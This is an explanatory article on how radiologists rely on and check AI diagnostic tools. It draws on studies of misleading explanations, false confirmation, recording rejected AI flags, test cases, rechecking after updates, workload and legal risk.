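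Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify its errors. Their figures only weakly support this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. They followed correct diagnoses more often with the reasoning, even when it contained mistakes, so it seems to have persuaded them more than it helped them check. However, only four of the step-by-step diagnoses were wrong, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

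The list of five did much worse when its first diagnosis was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list seems complete, so radiologists stop considering diagnoses not on it.

### When does an explanation expose an error?

An experiment mainly on non-specialists offers the best clue to why these results differ. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students judge a model's suggestions on 80 chest X-rays. Most participants had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. The researchers chose the images so that 30% of the suggestions were wrong. Each participant saw some suggestions alone, some with a heat map, some with a written explanation and some with both. Three experienced radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained.

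Explanations helped when their quality matched that of the suggestion. In one case, the model wrongly suggested a collapsed area of lung and gave poor explanations. Participants who saw the explanations caught the mistake more often than those who saw only the suggestion. In another case, the model wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, but its mostly correct explanations misled participants into agreeing.

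Written explanations misled participants the most. When the suggestion was wrong, participants who saw only text were right 6 to 7 percentage points less often than those who saw heat maps, with or without text. Yet participants liked text best, and they thought the version with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the version with text, although both used the same model. Text combined with a heat map worked best when the quality of the explanation matched that of the suggestion. Participants were then right about 6 points more often than with no explanation.

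Heat maps may have worked so well in Pesapane's simulation because they conflicted with the altered recommendations. GPT-4's reasoning was less likely to conflict with its diagnosis because the researchers had prompted it for an explanation that led to that diagnosis. DHInsights (2026) describes a related result from primary care physicians and lay people who judged images of skin lesions. Adding an explanation to the AI's prediction did more harm than good in some situations.

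A radiologist may reject an output because she thinks the software has marked a rib rather than a tumour. A heat map can support her only if it would look different with a tumour behind the rib. Often it would be centred on the same place either way, and then an earlier X-ray or a CT scan is a better test.

### Errors that agreement hides

Rosenbacke (2024), in *Heuristics and Errors in XAI-Augmented Clinical Decision-Making*, studied 330 clinical decisions by asking physicians to think aloud as they used AI. Some physicians who were unsure of their diagnosis changed it to a wrong one from the AI. This was common when the AI also gave an explanation. Rosenbacke attributes this to the "mere exposure effect", people's tendency to prefer what they have already encountered.

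In other cases the AI agreed with the physician's wrong diagnosis, so the physician did not look for further information. Rosenbacke calls this false confirmation. The study's 330 decisions in a research setting can show how such errors arise, but not how common they are in hospitals.

Most departmental measures start from a disagreement, so they would miss shared errors. To find those, a department would also have to review some cases in which everyone agreed.

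### Reading before seeing the output

The simplest measure is for radiologists to read the image before they see the output. In Pesapane's simulation, this gave little protection against wrong advice. Without heat maps, readers followed 36% of the shifted recommendations they saw before reading the image and 34% of those they saw afterwards.

The second figure probably understates how often radiologists gave up a correct first reading, because it is a share of all the cases, including those in which the first reading was already wrong. AuntMinnieEurope reports that the radiologists were right 86% of the time when they read the unaltered cases alone. If their first readings of the altered cases were about as accurate, they gave up roughly 39% of the correct ones (61 of 155).

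Reading the image before seeing the algorithm's output may also make correct advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions made physicians more accurate if they came before the physician had formed a hypothesis, but had little effect afterward.

A first reading still ensures that the radiologist has searched the whole image, and Pesapane's team suggests that she also write down her impression. A department could then calculate the two rates of reliance that Schemmer and colleagues proposed. The simulation did not test whether writing down the impression would change anyone's decisions.

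### Recording and following up rejections

Recording rejections in everyday work has reached the pilot stage. In a discussion at the European Congress of Radiology in March 2026, the AI consultant Sergey Morozov described a pilot project by Peter Mildenberger to let radiologists reject an AI result from within the archive where they view images (Carey, 2026, in *ECR*).

A click on a reject button shows that a radiologist disagreed, but not why. To test her reason, the department would need her to record it specifically enough for a colleague to check. A colleague could check "on the surgical scar, unchanged since 2023", but "scar" alone could refer to almost any mark near a scar. A menu of common reasons would make the records easier to count, though a busy radiologist might choose the first item. Lebovitz and colleagues' idea of requiring an explanation for each overruled output is also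 still a proposal.

Someone then has to find out which of the rejected flags were right. Morozov said that somebody should check what radiologists reject, but he didn't report a test of this. The researchers in the London screening study checked rejected flags retrospectively. A hospital could automatically link its records of rejections to later scans and diagnoses, which would take little of the radiologists' time.

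The department would need a lot of rejections to test a single reason. In the earlier calculation for 10,000 screened women, consultants rejected about 785 false flags and nine correct ones, so about 1.1% of the rejected flags marked a cancer. Suppose the department wants to show that the rate is below 0.5% when the reason is "only calcium". Even if none of these flags turns out to be a cancer, it needs *n* of them, where:

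*(1 − 0.005)ⁿ ≤ 0.05*

This gives about 600 rejections. If calcium were the reason for half of all rejections, a radiologist who read 5,000 mammograms a year would need three years to reach that number, plus time for any missed cancers to appear. A department that pooled the records of six such radiologists would reach it in six months, before the same follow-up.

### Comparing radiologists

Pooled records would also show whether radiologists disagree with the software about the same kinds of cases. Hugh Harvey, a radiologist at the consultancy Hardian Health, told the congress that trends matter more than single disagreements. If every radiologist in a department consistently disagrees with the AI, he said, the AI has a problem, but if only one does, the problem may be with that radiologist.

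This proposed comparison is a sensible way to decide what to investigate first, but it can't show who is right. All the radiologists in a department may have learned the same bad reason from one another, and the outlier may be the only one who checks. The comparison is also unreliable with small numbers of flags. A radiologist who rejects 15% of flags in the long run could easily reject anywhere from two to eight of the next 30, or 7% to 27%.

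Comparing radiologists on one kind of flag at a time would be more useful. A radiologist who rejects nearly all flags on masses, when her colleagues reject half, may be applying a reason too loosely. The department would still need to know how many of the extra flags she rejected marked cancers.

### Collections of errors and test cases

Several proposals would teach radiologists about the software's mistakes. Pesapane's team recommends training on common failures and lessons based on cases where people and AI disagreed. In an article for the American College of Radiology, the medical student Alexandra Hodder suggests that hospitals collect AI misinterpretations and use them to teach residents. For example, residents could review scans that the hospital's software had flagged for bleeding around the brain, decide whether they agreed and explain why. Neither source reports a test of whether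 such teaching improves later decisions.

A collection of errors that contained only false flags on shoulder blades would give residents an excuse to dismiss any flag there. They should also see correct flags in the same place, such as the one on the 85-year-old man's hidden tumour. The collection would also have to include cancers that the software left unmarked.

It would be better still if the cases came from the hospital's own patients. Pesapane writes that radiologists need to understand how a model fails in the local population. *Recognising errors in AI implementation in radiology* (Stogiannos, Cuocolo and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI failures, cites research in which performance fell by up to 24% when researchers tested tools on outside data. The errors found in a developer's test may therefore be a poor guide to the errors in a particular clinic.

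In 2005, Alberdi and colleagues suggested adding fictitious cases with wrong output to the normal workload. They did not test this idea, which would let radiologists practise and then learn the answer straight away. Later experiments also used deliberately wrong outputs, but mainly to measure how readers responded, not to train them.

Even a few test cases would greatly change what a radiologist encounters. If a tool misses six cancers in every 10,000 women, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year will encounter only about three unmarked cancers. Adding one test case for every 200 mammograms would give her 25 more cases a year, and at a minute each, she could read them all in less than half an hour. Most of the work would be preparing the cases and making sure that no invented finding got into a real patient's record.

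If the software were wrong in all 25 test cases, a radiologist might come to distrust it too much. Some cases should therefore include a correct flag that is easy to explain away, such as one on a malignant cluster of calcium that looks harmless at first. These would test her reasons for rejecting a flag more directly than another false flag would.

### Rechecking after an update

A sound reason for rejecting a tool's output may no longer hold after the tool is updated. Stogiannos and colleagues add that a tool's performance can also change with a hospital's equipment, patients or staff. They recommend that hospitals and vendors keep checking performance, but note that this is hard and that vendors don't always do it. They don't report testing whether these checks change how radiologists respond to the tool.

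Staff could recheck an error pattern by keeping a set of old cases with known outcomes and running them through the old and new versions of the model. In the earlier example of an update, the model's accuracy rose from 60% to 95% on breasts with scars but fell from 97.5% to 92.5% on the rest. With 20 scarred breasts, the number of correct outputs would rise from about 12 to 19, and staff would probably notice. With 20 breasts without scars, they would expect no more than one or two errors from either version. They would need about 200 breasts without scars to see a reasonably clear change, from five errors to 15.

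A department could learn from a small set of cases that an old error pattern had disappeared, but it would need a much larger set to find out whether new errors had appeared elsewhere. Until it had checked that larger set, the safest course would be to suspend the old reasons for rejecting outputs and check each disputed flag as if the tool were new.

Morozov also described systems that monitor how often radiologists and software agree and alert staff to changes. A sudden change in agreement on one kind of scan after an update would be a good reason to test more cases of that kind, but it would not show whether the model had improved or got worse. He wanted a hospital committee with the authority to act on such results, including by withdrawing a tool.

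### Time and alert load

Checking takes time. In the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, participants spent 36 seconds on an image without an explanation and 43 seconds on one with both text and a heat map. Seven extra seconds per patient would add about 12 minutes to a day with 100 patients. Specialists might be faster, but in the US breast department that Lebovitz and colleagues observed, radiologists had less than three minutes per patient on average.

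Recording every disagreement would take even longer. Harvey said that radiologists who use AI may see discrepancies in as many as 5% to 10% of their reports, and that all of these need reporting even though many are harmless. A department that used AI on 100,000 scans a year could have 10,000 discrepancies to report, which would take about 167 hours at one minute each. Harvey thought busy radiologists were unlikely even to search a manual for the vendor's email address, so he wanted vendors to let them report problems from the software they already use.

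A form that appears after every rejected mark would also be another alert, and it would add the most work on mammograms with many marks, which already took longer to read in Taib's experiment. Radiologists might accept a doubtful mark to avoid the form, or give a stock reason to dismiss it. A department could ask for a reason after only one rejection in five, but it would then take five times as long to collect enough rejections to test each reason.

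### The legal risk of a recorded disagreement

Some people at the congress session worried that a recorded disagreement could count against the radiologist. If she rejects a flag and the patient turns out to have cancer, the record shows that she overruled a correct flag. If she follows a false flag, the patient has a needless test, but the record shows no disagreement. She therefore has a reason to accept a flag she believes is false. This fits the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, in which radiologists ordered slightly fewer needless scans when they believed the AI's result would not stay on file.

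Recording a specific reason might protect a radiologist, because it would show that she had looked at the mark and had grounds for rejecting it at the time. A one-word reason would be less convincing. But a detailed record could also make it easier to show that she had relied on a rule her department already knew to be unsafe.

Carey reports that Harvey urged reluctant radiologists to focus on trends, which he considered more important than any one case. This may not reassure them, because his example of a trend was a radiologist who disagrees with the AI more than her colleagues do. Morozov said that a department's culture and leadership strongly affect how people feel about contradicting an opinion.

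A department could keep the reasons in a separate system for quality review and remove the radiologists' names. It could still count how often each reason was wrong, but it couldn't tell a radiologist which of her own rejections were mistakes. Whether a court could obtain the records would depend on local law.
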